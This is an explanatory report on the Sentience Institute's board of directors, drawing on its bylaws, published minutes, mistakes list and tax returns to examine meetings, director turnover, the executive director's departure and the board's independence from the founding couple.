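The board of directors is responsible for the institute's money and can hire or fire its executive director. Its basic rules are in the bylaws, which the Sentience Institute (2017) adopted on August 22 of that year. They require at least three directors, at least two regular meetings a year and a yearly review of the executive director. Directors serve two-year terms and have to take a year off after two terms in a row. (The maximum size of the board is anyone's guess, since the bylaws give it as "nine (11)".)

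According to the Sentience Institute's minutes for January 22, 2018, the directors decided to meet every quarter and to publish their minutes from then on. They would also have to disclose potential conflicts of interest on the institute's website. Jonas Vollmer became chair, with the job of working out how to review Kelly Witwicki, the executive director. The board chose not to publish minutes for 2017 because it hadn't made many major decisions that year.

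### Meetings and minutes

The board met quarterly only in 2019. For every other year from 2018 to 2023, it has published minutes of two meetings. Two a year satisfies the bylaws, although three of the meetings took place by email and two of those covered only one item.

The early minutes show the board frankly discussing whether the institute's research was having an effect. In July 2018 Witwicki told the board that the research was changing animal advocates' minds but not yet their actions. Vollmer suggested tracking the institute's influence more carefully. In April 2019 Max Daniel, the new chair, asked whether the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, had changed its strategy because of a case study on genetically modified food. Witwicki knew that the group had considered the study, but not whether it had changed anything as a result.

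After May 2020, the minutes list topics such as finances, research and personnel with nothing written under them, except for a sentence from August 2021 about keeping the investment strategy. At the end of that year, 80% of the institute's assets were in publicly traded securities, according to Intellispect, a nonprofit database. The blanks could be a fault in the web page, or the board may have stopped publishing details. No fuller version has turned up. The page also has a heading for 2024 with no meetings under it.

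The board kept one discussion confidential in April 2019 and another that August.

### Mistakes and insurance

The Sentience Institute also publishes a list of its mistakes, an idea it took from the charity evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators. The board reviewed the 2018 mistakes before they went online. The list has 30 entries for 2017 to 2022 and leaves out a few others for privacy.

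Some of the mistakes were serious for a research group. In 2019 the institute published estimates of factory farming that used too low a figure for the world's egg-laying hens and swapped two variables in the fish estimates. In 2022 it lost a large research grant after stressing its flexibility to a funder that wanted commitment and concrete plans. Others were minor, such as a TEDx talk title that didn't include the word "vegan".

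None of the 30 entries is about the board, and 18 of them date from the first two years. At least one mistake the board heard about is missing. In February 2019 the directors learned that the institute should probably have waited to hire a researcher, because Jacy Reese was too busy to train him properly. This may have been left out for privacy, although the minutes give the researcher's first name.

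By August 2019 the board had acquired liability insurance because the institute had become "more established and growing". This included directors and officers insurance, which helps pay the legal costs if someone sues directors over their decisions. That year the institute also had to pay a fine over its workers' compensation insurance. It had lost its policy and, on a broker's advice, paid for a new one, but the payment didn't count as buying the policy. The institute's insurance cost a total of $1,808 in 2021 and $1,255 in 2024, though the returns don't show which policies this covered.

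### Who has served on the board

The table shows the directors at the meetings with published minutes, plus those listed on the 2024 tax return. Kelly Witwicki and Kelly Anthis are the same person.

| Period | Directors | Chair | Founders' seats |
|---|---|---|---:|
| January 2018 to February 2019 | Diana Fleischman, Jonas Vollmer, Kelly Witwicki | Vollmer | 1 of 3 |
| April to November 2019 | Diana Fleischman, Max Daniel, Kelly Witwicki | Daniel | 1 of 3 |
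| May 2020 to September 2021 | Max Daniel, Jorge Lugo, Kelly Anthis, Jacy Anthis | Daniel | 2 of 4 |
| May 2022 to November 2023 | Jorge Lugo, Kelly Anthis, Jacy Anthis | Jacy Anthis | 2 of 3 |
| 2024 | Jorge Lugo, Sean Richardson, Kelly Anthis, Jacy Anthis | Jacy Anthis | 2 of 4 |

Vollmer was on the board of Sentience Politics, the founders' former employer, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*. In February 2019 he was thinking of leaving the institute's board for lack of time, and by April Daniel had replaced him. Fleischman left at the end of the year because she wanted fewer responsibilities.

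In November 2019 the board agreed that Jacy Anthis could serve temporarily if it hadn't found a replacement for Fleischman by December 31. The board welcomed Lugo in May 2020, but Anthis stayed on as a fourth director. He argued that a spare director would save the board from a rushed search if someone left. This proved useful when Daniel left, sometime between September 2021 and May 2022, but it also meant that Anthis, whose appointment was supposed to be temporary, became chair.

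Richardson's arrival is harder to date. The board had "Elections" on its agenda in November 2023, which may be when it chose him.

Kelly Anthis has been on the board since at least January 2018, longer than the four consecutive years that the 2017 bylaws allow. Her time as executive director may not count toward the limit, because that job came with an automatic seat. The board may also have changed the limit. It discussed its future composition on August 28, 2021, and voted by email nine days later on a change to the bylaws. The minutes don't include what the change was or whether it passed.

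### What happened when the executive director left

The yearly review of the executive director turned out lighter than the board had first planned. In February 2019 Vollmer thought it could rely mostly on the quarterly reports Witwicki was already writing, plus an account of some major decisions and how she had reached them. Witwicki would combine these in an annual report for the board to review.

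This saved work but meant that the person under review supplied most of the evidence. The directors did at least question it. When they discussed the first annual report in April, Daniel pointed out that some goals were specific, such as hiring two more people, and others were vague, such as using Reese's book to get articles into the mainstream media.

That November, Witwicki told the board that she wanted to leave the staff early in 2020 and go back to the technology industry. She would stay on the board as president and keep running the website as a volunteer. The board could either look for a new executive director or hire a part-time administrator to do only the essential paperwork. Under an administrator, the institute would work more like an academic group, with very independent researchers and less outreach.

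Witwicki thought this would suit a small research organization. Another argument for it was that a failed search for an executive director would waste time and leave the institute still needing an administrator. The board leaned toward an administrator and planned to return to the question in early January. It hasn't published minutes of a January meeting.

Nine days after the November meeting, the Sentience Institute published its yearly appeal, which didn't mention that its executive director planned to leave. The institute asked for $120,000 to hire researchers, and donors had already promised $87,500 of that. A donor deciding that December whether to pay for new staff would have wanted to know who was going to manage them, though there was a case for waiting to announce the departure because the board hadn't settled on a successor.

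The institute seems to have hired neither an executive director nor an administrator who stayed. It had no administrative staff by November 2020, and its later staff biographies don't name another executive director. It followed the rest of the plan by keeping researchers and doing less outreach.

Jacy Anthis appears to have taken over much of the management, without pay in later years. In May 2020 the board planned to hire someone that fall "to replace Jacy", which suggests he was leaving the paid staff too. But he was the contact for donors that November, and Give Freely lists him as the institute's principal officer in 2022. In 2024 he kept the books and signed the tax return.

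Other people shared the work. Ladak wrote the 2021 appeal. Michael Dello-Iacovo, who says he was the institute's "Strategy Lead & Researcher" from 2022 to 2024, advertised a research job there in March 2023. His departure may have contributed to the shortage of fundraising time that the institute mentioned in December 2024.

It is hard to tell how much work Anthis does. The 2024 return, as Siviq reproduces it, lists every director as working zero hours a week.

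This arrangement doesn't fit the bylaws, which make the executive director responsible for staff, finances and legal filings, and the chair responsible for organizing the board's yearly review of the executive director. Without an executive director, the board has no one to review under that rule. Since at least May 2022, the chair seems to have done much of the executive director's job.

### How independent is the board?

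From May 2022 to November 2023, a married couple held two of the three seats on the board. Under the 2017 bylaws, they could have approved a budget, elected a new director or removed Lugo without his agreement. They could even have changed the bylaws, which takes two-thirds of the directors. They would have needed his vote to merge or close the institute, since that takes three-quarters. (If the institute closes and the board can't choose another charity to receive its assets, they go to Animal Charity Evaluators.)

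The rules are much stricter when a director could gain financially. A conflict of interest includes anything that could benefit a director's spouse, and a director with a conflict must leave the room for the discussion and the vote. If the board had considered paying Jacy Anthis for research, for example, both founders would have had to leave, and only Lugo could have voted.

Lugo couldn't have approved the payment either, because paying a director requires the votes of two-thirds of all directors in office. Unless the 2021 vote changed these rules, the three-person board had no valid way to pay either founder.

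The institute's tax returns for 2021, 2022 and 2024 show no pay for any director. The 2024 return also reports no loans between the institute and its officers, and no "excess benefit transactions", in which an insider receives more from a charity than they give it. This is good evidence that the family has not used the institute to enrich itself, the most familiar danger of a family-run charity.

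It doesn't help with the other danger, that nobody can overrule the founders when they are wrong about strategy, hiring or investments. The only relevant outside standard in the bylaws is a rule, which they attribute to New York state law, that no employee may chair the board. Anthis was chair when he listed his position as "Co-Founder and Research Fellow" in *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). An unpaid fellow is arguably a volunteer, so the institute may well comply with the rule. But the rule is probably meant to separate management from the people who supervise it, and the institute has barely done that since Daniel left. Under the 2017 bylaws, directors even send their yearly conflict disclosures to the chair.

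The institute's small size excuses some of this. Three outside directors left in about three years, at least two of them for lack of time, and a charity with a few researchers can't easily attract replacements for an unpaid job. Lugo attended all eight recorded meetings from May 2020 on, so the founders weren't meeting without him. The institute has also put its bylaws, minutes and mistakes online, which gives outsiders more to criticize.

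That openness was weakest when it would have been most useful. The blank minutes include those of all four meetings held while the couple had a majority on the board. If the board chose to leave out the details, it stopped showing donors its decisions at about the time its outside members lost their majority.

Other checks are limited too. In July 2018 the directors supported creating a board of advisers, and Witwicki had already written to possible members, but there is no mention of the advisory board in the later minutes. The full Form 990 has governance questions that the short form lacks, so the institute's 2022 return is a better source than its 2023 and 2024 returns for its own account of the board's independence.

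Richardson's arrival reduced the founders' share of the seats to half, so under the 2017 rules they can no longer elect or remove directors by themselves. Two of the four directors are still enough to hold a meeting, so the couple could make routine decisions alone, but the board's record of full attendance makes that unlikely. One more director from outside the family would give outsiders a majority for the first time since 2019.
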